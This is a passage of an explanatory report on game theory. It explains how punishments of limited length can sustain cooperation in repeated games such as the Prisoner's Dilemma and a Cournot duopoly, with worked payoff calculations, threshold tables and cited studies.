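# Limited retaliation strategies in repeated games: how punishment of bounded length sustains cooperation

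## Repeated games, patience and credible threats

A repeated game is a model of people, firms or countries who face the same decision repeatedly and can see what the others did before. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, use repeated games to explain how cooperation can last when no court or contract enforces it. Their usual explanation is that a player who cheats gains today but loses later, when the others retaliate by no longer cooperating. Social scientists apply the theory to firms that collude to keep prices high, to farmers who share pastures or irrigation systems and to countries that sign environmental agreements, according to *Popular information*, a summary for general readers on the Nobel Prize website.

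A limited retaliation strategy is one form of this threat. Players follow a planned path of cooperative actions, answer any departure from it with a punishment of bounded length, and then return to the path. A permanent punishment is harsher but easier to analyse, so the theory usually starts with it.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For instance, if two sellers have agreed on a high price, cooperating means keeping to it and defecting means undercutting it. The running example uses the payoffs below, with player 1's first in each cell.

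| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 10, 10 | 0, 13 |
| Player 1 defects | 13, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A player who defects gets 13 instead of 10 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 10 each by cooperating.

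Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, the one-round game that the players repeat. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) defines a Nash equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is optimal against the strategies of the others. This report calls an action that is a best reply to itself, as defection is here, the Nash action.

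Most of what follows depends on two differences in the table. A lone defector gets 3 more than it would have by cooperating, and mutual defection leaves each player 9 worse off per round than mutual cooperation.

### Repetition and discounting

In a repeated game, the same two players meet round after round, and after each round both see what the other did. The history is the record of past play. A strategy is a rule that fixes an action for every history that could arise, including histories that would never arise if everyone followed the rule. The number of actions a strategy must specify grows quickly with the number of rounds. The first round of a Prisoner's Dilemma can end in four ways, so a strategy for two rounds specifies five actions, one for the first round and one for the second round after each of the four outcomes.

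The economist Thomas Schelling described in 1956 why repetition might help sustain cooperation, before game theory had the tools to prove it. In a passage that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences quotes, he wrote that many agreements hold only because the parties recognise future opportunities "whose value outweighs the momentary gain from cheating in the present instance". He also thought that parties with no future together could create something like one by splitting a single bargain into consecutive parts, an idea that theorists needed more than forty years to work out in full.

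To compare a gain now with a loss later, the players need an exchange rate between rounds. This is the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a payoff one round later. A payoff two rounds later has weight δ², and so on, so a stream of payoffs x₀, x₁, x₂, … has the present value

x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …

A payoff of x in every round has a present value of x/(1−δ). With δ = 0.9, permanent mutual cooperation is therefore worth 10/0.1 = 100, and permanent mutual defection is worth 1/0.1 = 10. Many authors multiply present values by (1−δ), which converts them to an average per round (here 10 and 1) and does not change any comparison between strategies.

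The discount factor δ combines patience with the continuation probability. Patience is how much a player values a later payoff relative to the same payoff now, and the continuation probability is the chance that another round follows the present one. Suppose that a player values a payoff one round later at 0.95 of the same payoff today, and that after every round there is a 0.8 chance of another. The players reach the round t steps ahead with probability 0.8ᵗ, and patience gives a payoff there a weight of 0.95ᵗ, so its overall weight is (0.95 × 0.8)ᵗ, which is ordinary discounting with δ = 0.76.

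An infinitely repeated game is more realistic than its name suggests, because it can also describe a game that ends at random. With a continuation probability of 0.8, the game lasts five rounds on average and is certain to stop eventually. The model requires that the players never know that a round is the last. If they do know, they can reason backwards from the end, and cooperation in a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma unravels.

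Repetition alone does not produce cooperation, however large δ is. If one player defects in every round regardless of history, the other's best response is to do the same, so permanent defection is still an equilibrium. Repetition adds other equilibria, and these depend on threats.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

Nash equilibrium is a poor guide to which threats are credible, because it only requires strategies to be optimal in the situations that arise when everyone follows them. A threat that works is never carried out, so Nash equilibrium does not account for how much carrying it out would hurt the player who made it.

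*Repeated Games*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, gives an example of a Nash equilibrium that depends on a threat that isn't credible. One firm has a market to itself, and a second firm decides whether to enter. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent either shares the market, for 1 each, or starts a price war, for −1 each. Suppose the incumbent announces that it will start a price war if the entrant comes in, and the entrant stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium because the entrant prefers 0 to −1 and the incumbent gets 2 without having to fight. But if the entrant came in anyway, the incumbent would share, since 1 is better than −1. An entrant who sees this will ignore the announcement and enter.

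Reinhard Selten ruled such cases out in 1965 with a stricter requirement. A subgame is the rest of a game from a point at which everyone knows what has happened so far. Strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players would never reach by following these strategies. The price-war threat fails this requirement because fighting is not a best reply in the subgame after entry.

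In a repeated game with observed actions, a new subgame begins after every history. The requirement therefore covers the rounds after a player has cheated, when the others are supposed to punish. Punishment often hurts the punisher too, as when two sellers in a price war both lose money. Retaliation is credible only if each player, when the time comes, would rather punish than do anything else.

### The one-shot deviation test

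The one-shot deviation test makes it easier to check whether strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium. Checking every possible deviation seems impractical because there are infinitely many histories, and after each one a player could deviate in infinitely many ways, such as by defecting in every third round forever. The test considers only deviations in which one player departs from the strategy in the current round and follows it again from the next round on, while everyone else follows theirs throughout. If no player gains from such a deviation after any history, the strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium. The converse also holds, because a player who could gain from a single deviation would have a reason not to follow the strategy.

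Testing single departures is sufficient because players discount future payoffs. Suppose that some elaborate plan of departures did bring a gain. Payoffs in the running example lie between 0 and 13, so everything that happens from round T onward can change a player's present value by at most δᵀ × 13/(1−δ). That bound shrinks towards zero as T grows; with δ = 0.9 and T = 100 it is below 0.004. For a large enough T, the player can therefore drop all departures from round T onward and still keep some of the gain. The remaining plan has a finite number of rounds in which the player might depart. After the last of these the player obeys, so it is a single departure and, by the test, it does not pay. The player can drop it without loss. The same argument applies to each earlier departure in turn, until none remain. The player would then be obeying in every round and yet be better off than by obeying,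 which is a contradiction, so no profitable plan exists.

The first application of the test, also from MIT OpenCourseWare, is the entry game played forever by the same two firms. The incumbent fights every entry until it has shared the market once, and from then on it always shares. The entrant stays out until the incumbent has shared once, then enters in every later round. Only two kinds of history need checking, those in which the incumbent has never shared and those in which it has.

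If the incumbent has shared before, neither firm's action today affects the future, so only today's payoffs matter, and entering and sharing are best replies. If the incumbent has never shared, the entrant stays out because it prefers 0 to the −1 it would get in a price war. If one enters anyway, an incumbent that fights loses 1 now but keeps the market to itself afterwards, for a total of −1 + 2δ/(1−δ). Sharing is worth 1 + δ/(1−δ). Fighting is at least as good when δ/(1−δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. The threat to fight, which is not credible in a single round, is credible between patient firms because an incumbent that shares once loses its monopoly permanently.

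### Grim trigger

Grim trigger is the simplest strategy for sustaining cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating until either player defects, after which both defect forever. The histories again fall into two kinds, those with no defection and those with at least one.

Take a history without any defection. A player who obeys gets 10 in every round. A player who defects gets 13 now and 1 in every later round. In averages per round, cooperating pays if

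10 ≥ 13(1−δ) + δ.

The right-hand side equals 13 − 12δ, so the condition is δ ≥ 1/4. The differences in the payoff table give the same threshold. A player who defects gains 3 now but loses 9 in each later round. That loss has a present value of 9δ/(1−δ), which is at least 3 exactly when δ ≥ 1/4. At δ = 0.2, defecting is better, with a present value of 13.25 against 12.5 for cooperating. At δ = 0.9, defecting is worth 22 and cooperating 100.

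Once either player has defected, both will defect in every later round, whatever happens. A player who defects today therefore gets 1, while one who cooperates gets 0 and doesn't change later play. This makes defecting a best reply at every value of δ, both for the player who was cheated and for the one who cheated. The threat is credible because it consists only of Nash equilibrium actions of the one-shot game, which players will take without any further threat.

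Grim trigger thus passes the test after every history if δ ≥ 1/4. This condition is easy to meet, since players who care about the next round as much as this one need only a one-in-four chance that it will take place. In other games too, the threshold is the gain from the best deviation divided by the difference between the deviation payoff and the Nash payoff, which here is (13−10)/(13−1).

Tit-for-tat, the better-known rule of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, is not subgame perfect in the running example at any discount factor. Two players who use it cooperate throughout, as they would under grim trigger, but the two rules differ after one player defects alone. Under tit-for-tat, the victim then defects while the offender cooperates, and they swap roles every round without end. The victim's payoffs run 13, 0, 13, 0, …, with a present value of 13/(1−δ²). If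 the victim ignored the defection instead, cooperation would resume and the victim would get 10/(1−δ), which is more whenever δ exceeds 0.3. If δ is below 0.3, a player gains by defecting in the first place. At exactly 0.3, the rule fails after a round of mutual defection, when a player would do better to cooperate once than to keep defecting. With the payoffs 5, 6, 0 and 1 that MIT OpenCourseWare uses, tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only at δ = 1/5.

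### The folk theorems

Grim trigger works in many games besides the Prisoner's Dilemma. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proposed the strategies behind the general result. Under this result, sufficiently patient players can sustain, in a subgame perfect equilibrium, any feasible payoff combination that gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does. They do so by switching permanently to that Nash equilibrium after any deviation. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the range to every feasible combination that gives each player more than the minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds optimally. Their result holds for all two-player games, and for games with three or more players if payoffs can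 vary independently enough for the group to reward those who punish.

The extension adds nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the minimax payoff is 1, the same as the payoff from mutual defection. It matters in games where the worst punishment is harsher than any Nash equilibrium. When players are patient, many outcomes are possible in equilibrium, including permanent defection, and neither theorem gives a reason to expect one over another.

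Friedman's punishment never ends, which is much more than deterrence requires. At δ = 0.9, a defector in the running example gains 3 and then suffers a loss with a present value of 81. The cheated player bears the same loss of 9 in every later round, and no later good conduct can restore cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players uses a different scheme, in which both players punish for a fixed number of rounds, return to the original path, and restart the punishment if anyone deviates. Can a punishment that ends also deter defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma?

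## Writing the strategy down

A temporary punishment can deter defection if the offender loses more from it than they gained by defecting. Checking whether a particular punishment does this requires a strategy that specifies an action for every history. "Punish for a while, then forgive" leaves the action unspecified for many histories, such as those in which the victim fails to punish or someone cheats again as soon as cooperation resumes.

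A limited retaliation strategy specifies the planned path, what counts as a deviation from it, how long the retaliation lasts, and how play returns to the path. The simplest planned path in the running example is mutual cooperation in every round, though a path may also change over time. A deviation is usually any action by either player that differs from the one the strategy prescribes at that point. Retaliation can last a constant number of rounds k, or its length can depend on when the deviation happened and who committed it. Play can return to the path unconditionally or only if both players carried out the punishment.

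### A machine with two phases

Game theorists often write a strategy as a small machine with a set of states, an action for each state and a rule for moving between states. In the fixed-count version of limited retaliation, the state is r, the number of punishment rounds left, which starts at 0.

- Cooperative phase (r = 0): each player takes the planned action. If both do so, r stays at 0. If either does not, r becomes k.
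- Punishment phase (r above 0): each player defects. After the round r falls by 1, whatever the players did.

With mutual cooperation as the planned path, the machine has only k + 1 states, however long the game has run. Two histories that leave r at the same value lead to the same future play, so the one-shot deviation test needs only k + 1 checks to cover infinitely many histories. Grim trigger is the limiting case in which r never falls.

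Suppose that k = 2 and that player 2 defects once, in round 3.

| Round | r before the round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | r after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | cooperates | cooperates | 10, 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | cooperates | cooperates | 10, 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | cooperates | defects | 0, 13 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | defects | defects | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | defects | defects | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | cooperates | cooperates | 10, 10 | 0 |

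Over rounds 3 to 5, player 2 gets 15 in total and player 1 gets 2, whereas cooperation would have given each of them 30. Player 1 loses 10 in the round of the defection and another 18 in the two rounds of punishment, so the scheme deters cheating but does not compensate the victim.

### Counting the punishment rounds

In round 6 both players cooperate although both defected in rounds 4 and 5. They have to disregard those two defections, because the strategy required them. In the machine, a defection starts a punishment only if r was 0 when it happened. The shorthand "cooperate unless someone has defected in the last two rounds" omits this condition. Players who followed it would defect in round 6 because of the defections in rounds 4 and 5, and they would keep defecting in every later round for the same reason, so the shorthand describes grim trigger.

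For the same reason, players cannot work out r from the last k rounds alone. Suppose k = 2 and both players defected in each of the last two rounds. These rounds may be a completed punishment, in which case the players should now cooperate. Or both players may have deviated in the first of the two rounds and started the punishment in the second, in which case one more round of defection is due. To tell the cases apart, the players must keep count from the start.

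Punishment starts in the round after the deviation. At the end of the deviation round, r is set to k, and it first falls after the first round of punishment. A programmer who sets r to k and subtracts 1 in the same round makes every punishment one round too short, so with k = 1 there is no punishment. Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026), in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, avoid the problem by numbering the rounds. After a deviation in round τ with a retaliation of m rounds, both players defect from round τ + 1 to round τ + m and cooperate again in round τ + m + 1. In the trace above, τ is 3 and m is 2, so they defect in rounds 4 and 5 and cooperate again in round 6.

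### Why the offender defects too

Player 2 also defects in rounds 4 and 5, which may seem odd, since player 2 is the one who cheated and has no grievance. A more natural rule might be that each player punishes only the other's defections. Grim trigger has a "naive" version of this kind, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, ignoring its own past defections.

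Naive grim trigger fails the one-shot deviation test. Suppose player 2 has just defected alone for the first time. Player 1 will defect forever from the next round on, but has not defected yet, so under the naive rule player 2 cooperates in the next round. Player 2 then gets 0 in that round and, after seeing player 1 defect, switches to defection and gets 1 in every later round. Defecting immediately would give player 2 1 in that round too, without changing later payoffs. This deviation gains 1 at every discount factor, so the naive strategies are never subgame perfect. They are still a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 1/4, because the deviation is profitable only after a defection that does not occur when both players follow the strategy.

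The same reasoning applies to a punishment of k rounds. If player 1 will defect for k rounds whatever player 2 does, player 2 loses 1 in each round by cooperating and gains nothing for it. An offender would cooperate under punishment only if refusing brought some further penalty. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) describes the offender's defection as self-defence, since the offender knows that retaliation is coming and the Nash action is the safe reply.

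Having both players defect also gives them less to keep track of. The punishment is the same whichever player deviated, so they only have to agree on whether and when someone did.

### Four versions of the retaliation

The fixed count runs down no matter what the players do during the punishment. Other versions treat disobedience during the punishment as a new offence, or forgive less readily. The table compares three versions, again with k = 2 and a first defection by player 2 in round 3. The middle column shows what happens if player 1 then fails to punish, and the last column shows what happens if both players punish correctly but player 2 defects again in round 9.

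| Version | Player 1 cooperates in round 4 | Player 2 defects again in round 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | Both defect in round 5 and cooperate from round 6 | Both defect in rounds 10 and 11 and cooperate from round 12 |
| Restarting count | Both defect in rounds 5 and 6 and cooperate from round 7 | Both defect in rounds 10 and 11 and cooperate from round 12 |
| One forgiven deviation | Both defect from round 5 to the end | Both defect from round 10 to the end |

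Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players uses the restarting count. Restarting the count gives players a reason to carry out a punishment that hurts them. They don't need that reason in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is already the best reply to defection.

The version with one forgiven deviation comes from Parilina and colleagues, who study games with a known last round. They list the histories after which a player cooperates and prescribe defection after all others. A player cooperates if nobody has ever defected, or if one player defected alone, both then served the full punishment, and both have cooperated since. Any other deviation, including a first defection that both players commit in the same round, leads to defection until the end of the game. The length of the punishment for the forgiven deviation depends on the round in which it occurred and on which player deviated,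 because the two players may differ in patience and in how much they gain by cheating.

A fourth version replaces the count of rounds with a share of the time left. Hao and colleagues use it for revision games, in which players can revise their actions at random moments before a deadline. If someone deviates when a time t remains, both players choose the Nash action whenever they get a chance to revise during the next qt units of time, where q is a fraction between 0 and 1. For example, with ten minutes left and q = 0.4, the retaliation lasts four minutes, even if no chance to revise arises in that time. The players then return to the plan regardless of what happened during the retaliation, as they do under the fixed count.

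### Where the path resumes

If the planned path is mutual cooperation in every round, returning to it means cooperating again. If the path changes over time, the strategy must also specify whether the players resume where they left off or skip to the point they would have reached without the punishment.

Suppose two players agree to take turns defecting while the other cooperates, with player 1 defecting in odd rounds and player 2 in even rounds. Each alternates between 13 and 0, for an average of 6.5, which is less than mutual cooperation would give but much more than the 1 from mutual defection. If player 2 also defects in round 3, which was player 1's turn, then with k = 1 both defect in round 4. If play then returns to the calendar, round 5 is player 1's turn again, and player 2 never recovers the turn lost in round 4. If the path instead resumes where it stopped, player 2 takes the postponed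 turn in round 5. The calendar rule is harsher on player 2 here only because the punishment fell in an even round. With k = 2, the punishment would cover rounds 4 and 5, and under the calendar rule each player would lose one turn.

Under the strategies of Hao and colleagues, players resume after a punishment with the action originally planned for that time. In the example with ten minutes left, they return to the action planned for six minutes before the deadline. The plans start with full cooperation and become less cooperative as the deadline approaches, so the players never recover the more cooperative actions they missed.

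### Finite punishments without discounting

The idea of a punishment that ends came from games in which players do not discount. Robert Aumann recounts its origin in his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace* (2005). In 1976, Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proved that every outcome sustained by a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game can also be sustained by a subgame perfect one. Ariel Rubinstein independently reached a similar result at the same time, and both proofs appeared in print only in 1994. Aumann and Shapley wrote their paper, *Long-Term Competition* (1994), with rivalry between nations in mind. Sorin summarises the strategy in *Aumann and Game Theory* (2023): the players follow the plan, punish the last defector for a long but finite number of rounds, and then resume the plan.

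Aumann illustrates the proof with a game between Rowena and Colin. Rowena chooses between an even division, which gives both players 10, and a greedy one, which gives her 100 and Colin 1. At the same time, Colin chooses whether to accept the division or cancel it. If he cancels, both get nothing. In the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, Rowena chooses the greedy division and Colin accepts it. Friedman's strategies punish by switching to the Nash equilibrium, which would not deter Rowena because it is her favourite outcome. Colin can deter her only by cancelling, which hurts him too.

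Colin's threat to cancel forever after one greedy division would not be credible, because carrying it out would leave Colin with nothing in every later round. In Aumann's sketch, Colin therefore cancels only until the greedy division has become unprofitable. Rowena gained 90 from it and loses 10 in each cancelled round, so nine cancelled rounds offset the gain. If Colin fails to cancel, Rowena has to punish Colin by dividing greedily. The rule refers to the last defector because any player who skips a required punishment becomes the most recent offender and is punished next.

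The absence of discounting makes a finite punishment cheap for the punisher. In these games, a player's payoff is the long-run average per round. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, write it as

lim inf (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T)/T as T → ∞,

where lim inf, the lower limit, is the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning. Any finite run of rounds drops out of this payoff. A single defection in the running example adds 3 to the total and thus 3/T to the average after T rounds, which vanishes as T grows. Nine cancelled rounds take 90 from Colin's total and nothing from Colin's long-run average, whereas cancelling forever would reduce that average from 10 to 0.

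One defection thus gains nothing, but a player might defect again each time cooperation resumes, so the punishment must be long enough to prevent this too. If Colin cancels for eight rounds after every greedy division, Rowena can collect 100 every nine rounds, an average of about 11.1, which is more than the 10 she gets from dividing evenly. With nine cancelled rounds, her average falls to exactly 10, so she no longer gains by defecting. In the running example, one round of punishment is enough, because a player who alternates between defecting alone and being punished averages (13 + 1)/2 = 7.

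### Punishments that grow with the date

Dargaj and Simonsen use a punishment whose length depends on when a deviation is detected. They look for strategies that a computer program can carry out but to which no program can compute a best reply. Their construction includes rounds in which one player tests the other, and the tester may discover a wrong answer only much later. If the tester detects a deviation in round T, it holds the offender to the minimax payoff (1 in the running example) for the next T² − T rounds, that is, until round T².

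By round T² the punishment has taken up all but T of the rounds played so far. Even if the offender got 13 in every one of those T rounds, the average in the running example is then at most

(13T + (T² − T))/T² = 1 + 12/T.

After a deviation detected in round 10, the punishment lasts 90 rounds and leaves the deviator's average payoff at 2.2 or less. If the tester detects another deviation in round 101, the punishment runs until round 10,201 and brings the average down to 1.12 or less. A player who deviates only finitely many times eventually returns to the path for good, so their long-run average is the same as if they had never deviated. If a player keeps deviating forever, their running average may recover between punishments, but each new punishment pushes it back down, closer to 1 than before. The lower limit depends on those low points, so endless deviation earns at most 1, compared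 with 10 for obeying.

A punishment of this kind outweighs everything the offender has earned so far, so it works without anyone calculating how much a deviation gains. But both players lose far more rounds of cooperation when the same offence happens late.

Once players discount future payoffs, a gain in one round no longer vanishes, and lengthening the punishment may not help. At δ = 0.9, Rowena would lose a present value of 10 × 0.9/0.1 = 90 if the cancelling went on forever. She gains exactly that much from one greedy division, so any punishment that ends is too weak to deter her.

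## Setting the length of the retaliation

The length of a retaliation depends on how much an offender gains and how much each round of punishment takes away. The deviation gain G is the most a player can add to the present payoff by leaving the planned action. The retaliation loss L is the planned payoff in one round minus the payoff in a round of punishment. In the running example, G is 13 − 10 = 3 and L is 10 − 1 = 9. For Rowena, G was 90 and L was only 10, so Colin had to cancel often.

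Suppose both players are on the planned path and one of them deviates once, as in the one-shot deviation test. The deviator gains G in the current round and loses L in each of the next k rounds. After that both players are back on the path and payoffs are the same as if nobody had deviated, so those rounds cancel out. A loss j rounds ahead has weight δʲ, so the deviation does not pay if

G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

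This condition does not include the cheated player's payoff, which is 0 in the running example, because the offender never receives it. The condition also covers only departures from the planned path, so the players' willingness to carry out the punishment must be checked separately. That check is easy when the punishment is the Nash action.

### The running example

With G = 3 and L = 9, the sum δ + δ² + … + δᵏ must be at least 1/3. The sum equals δ(1−δᵏ)/(1−δ), and multiplying out gives

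4δ − 3δᵏ⁺¹ ≥ 1.

For one round of retaliation, the condition is δ ≥ 1/3. Longer retaliations have no convenient general formula for the least δ, but it is easy to find numerically. In *Lecture 5*, Magazinnik rearranges the condition for any Prisoner's Dilemma into grim trigger's threshold plus a positive term that shrinks as k grows. In the running example this gives δ ≥ 1/4 + (3/4)δᵏ⁺¹, so limited retaliation always requires more patience than grim trigger.

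The table gives the lowest δ for each length of retaliation. The last two columns give the present value of the offender's loss, to compare with the gain of 3.

| Retaliation length k | Least δ | Loss at δ = 0.3 | Loss at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 2.70 | 8.10 |
| 2 | 0.264 | 3.51 | 15.39 |
| 3 | 0.253 | 3.75 | 21.95 |
| 4 | 0.251 | 3.83 | 27.86 |
| Permanent | 0.250 | 3.86 | 81.00 |

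The second round of punishment lowers the threshold by about 0.07, and all later rounds together lower it by only 0.014 more. The benefit of extra rounds shrinks this quickly because k rounds inflict a share 1 − δᵏ of the loss from permanent punishment. When δ is about 1/4, one round inflicts about three quarters of that loss, and two rounds inflict about fifteen sixteenths.

At δ = 0.9, one round inflicts only a tenth of the permanent loss, and each extra round adds nearly as much as the one before. But one round is enough to deter players this patient, since the offender loses 8.1 from it and gains only 3 from the offense. In this game, then, a longer retaliation adds little when players are impatient and is unnecessary when they are patient.

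### The shortest retaliation that works

Solving the condition for k gives the shortest sufficient retaliation at a given δ. It is the smallest whole number k with

k ≥ ln(1 − (G/L)(1−δ)/δ) / ln δ.

The formula works only if δ exceeds G/(G+L), the threshold for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. When δ equals that threshold, the formula contains the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, and only a permanent punishment is long enough, as with Rowena at δ = 0.9.

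In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.36 at δ = 0.9, so one round is enough. It is 1.25 at δ = 0.3, which requires two rounds, and 2.2 at δ = 0.26, which requires three. The required length grows without limit as δ falls towards 1/4, but it exceeds three rounds only if δ lies between 0.250 and about 0.253. Parilina and colleagues derive the same minimum for games with a known last round, where it does not depend on the round in which a player deviates.

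Apart from patience, only the ratio G/L matters. In the running example it is 1/3, which is also the least δ for one round. There are three ways to lower it by changing a payoff by 1:

- If mutual cooperation pays 11 instead of 10, the ratio falls to 2/10.
- If a lone defector gets 12 instead of 13, it falls to 2/9.
- If mutual defection pays 0 instead of 1, it falls to 3/10.

Raising the cooperative payoff shortens the minimum retaliation most because it both reduces the temptation to defect and increases what the offender loses. Parilina and colleagues prove that the minimum length moves in these directions for any Prisoner's Dilemma, and that it is most sensitive to a given percentage change in the cooperative payoff.

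As δ approaches 1, the required k approaches G/L, the minimum for players who do not discount. Players who discount even slightly need more than G/L rounds. If the gain is at least as large as the loss from one round of punishment, a one-round retaliation therefore fails no matter how patient they are.

Lecturers' standard examples differ in how G compares with L. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with G = 1 and L = 2, and concludes that a punishment of any length works if δ is close enough to 1. That is true of Osborne's payoffs but not of those in Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, where G and L are both 1. Muñoz-Garcia (2014), in *Repeated games - Extensions*, uses the auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's, which colluded over commissions for seven years. In the example, each house earns $5 million if both charge 8% and $4 million if both charge 6%. A house that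 charges 6% while the other charges 8% earns $7 million, so G = 2 and L = 1.

The table gives the least δ in each of these games.

| Game | G/L | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Four rounds | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osborne | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.366 | 0.343 | 0.336 | 0.333 |
| Slantchev | 1 | none | 0.618 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.500 |
| Muñoz-Garcia | 2 | none | none | 0.811 | 0.741 | 0.667 |

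Extra rounds of punishment deter defection more when the temptation is large. The auction houses must be fairly patient to collude at all, so they still care about the third and fourth rounds of a punishment. For them, a three-round retaliation is noticeably weaker than a permanent one, whereas in the running example the two are almost equally strong.

A ratio of 1 or more is common in models of price competition. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on cartels, includes an exercise in which two sellers share the market at the monopoly price. A seller who undercuts the other very slightly takes the whole market and almost doubles its profit, while a price war reduces profits to zero. So G is practically equal to L, as in Slantchev's game.

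Players can make each punishment round harsher instead of adding rounds. If the auction houses punish by both charging 4%, each earns nothing in that round, so L rises from 1 to 5. A single round is then enough to sustain cooperation when δ ≥ 2/5, well below the 2/3 that permanent reversion to 6% requires. But charging 4% is not the Nash action, so the houses need a reason to carry out the punishment.

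### Is a longer retaliation ever worse?

The length condition sets a minimum for k but no maximum. If nobody deviates, the players never carry out the punishment, so its length doesn't affect their payoffs. The usual argument for keeping it short is that people make mistakes, and a long punishment then destroys cooperation for no purpose.

*Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) gives a different reason, which applies even when players make no mistakes. In its model, each state of a player's machine costs λ, and payoffs are long-run averages. Grim trigger fails at any positive λ because cooperating players never use its punishment state, so a player would save λ by removing it.

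The remedy is to start with the punishment. Both players defect for the first N rounds and then cooperate forever, and any deviation restarts the sequence. This uses all N + 1 states. A player who always defects needs only one state, and earns 13 in one of every N + 1 rounds and 1 in each of the others.

In the running example with N = 1, always defecting averages 7 and costs λ, while cooperating averages 10 and costs 2λ. Cooperating is at least as good if λ ≤ 3. With N = 2 the defector's average falls to 5, but cooperating now takes three states and is worthwhile only if λ ≤ 2.5. The longer phase deters better and yet survives a smaller range of costs. In general the highest cost that cooperation can bear is

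(NL − G) / (N(N+1)),

and the best N is the one that maximises this. It is always finite. For the auction houses' payoffs it is four or five rounds, although three are the minimum for deterrence. The result is for Nash equilibrium, which is less demanding than subgame perfection.

### When the players differ

So far both players have had the same δ and the same temptation. If these differ between the players, each player has a separate length condition, and a retaliation long enough to deter one may be too short to deter the other.

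Parilina and colleagues work out several cases with payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection, so that L = 7 for both players. In one case, both players gain 5 by defecting, but player 1 has a δ of 0.9 and player 2 has a δ of 0.45. One round of retaliation is enough to deter player 1, but deterring player 2 takes three. In another case, both have a δ of 0.8, but player 1 gains 6 by defecting and player 2 gains 1, so deterring player 1 takes two rounds and deterring player 2 takes one.

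The two differences can also reinforce each other. If player 1 gains 6 and has a δ of 0.47, the minimum is five rounds, while one round is enough for a player 2 who gains 1 and has a δ of 0.99. Player 1 requires five rounds because a δ of 0.47 is barely above the threshold for permanent punishment, 6/13 (about 0.462), and the required length rises steeply near that threshold.

If the strategy uses the same k for everyone, k must be large enough to deter the player who needs the longest retaliation. In the last case, player 2 would then face five rounds of retaliation for a deviation that one round deters, and player 1 would have to go through all five as well. The strategy of Parilina and colleagues avoids this by making the length depend on who deviated.

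If one player is too impatient, no length of retaliation k sustains cooperation, however patient the other player is. Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, notes that grim trigger is an equilibrium only if every player's discount factor is above the threshold. A finite spell of the same punishment deters even less than a permanent one. Maor mainly studies players who do not know each other's discount factors and so cannot simply compute the right length.

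### Choosing how much to cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players either cooperate fully or not at all. Firms that restrict output can choose how much to restrict it, and this changes how much cooperation a short retaliation can sustain.

In a Cournot duopoly, two firms produce the same good and choose their quantities q₁ and q₂ at the same time. In this example, the good sells for 10 − q₁ − q₂, and each unit costs 5 to make. If the other firm produces q, a firm that produces x earns x(5 − q − x). Its best choice is x = (5 − q)/2, which earns (5 − q)²/4.

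In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 5/3 and earns 25/9, or about 2.778. Their joint profit is highest if they agree to produce 1.25 each, or 2.5 in total, which earns each firm 3.125. A firm that cheats on this agreement produces 1.875 and earns about 3.516. So G is about 0.391, and L is about 0.347 if the punishment is a return to the Nash output.

The ratio G/L is 9/8, so one round of punishment cannot sustain full collusion at any δ. Two rounds can sustain it if δ is at least 0.673, and three rounds can if δ is at least 0.584. Grim trigger requires a δ of at least 9/17, or about 0.529.

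In MIT OpenCourseWare's version of the same model, which allows any number of firms, grim trigger's threshold rises towards 1 as the number of firms grows. Its profit formulas imply that the ratio G/L for n firms is (n+1)²/(4n). With ten firms this is just over 3, so even very patient firms need at least four rounds of punishment.

The two firms do not have to insist on full collusion, however. If each agrees to produce some q between 1.25 and 5/3, the deviation gain and the retaliation loss are

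G = (5 − 3q)²/4 and L = (5 − 3q)(6q − 5)/9.

Both reach zero at the Nash output of 5/3, but the gain contains the square of 5 − 3q and the loss contains it only once. Moving a little way from full collusion towards the Nash output therefore reduces the temptation much faster than the deterrent. Writing S for δ + δ² + … + δᵏ, the length condition becomes

q ≥ (45 + 20S)/(27 + 24S).

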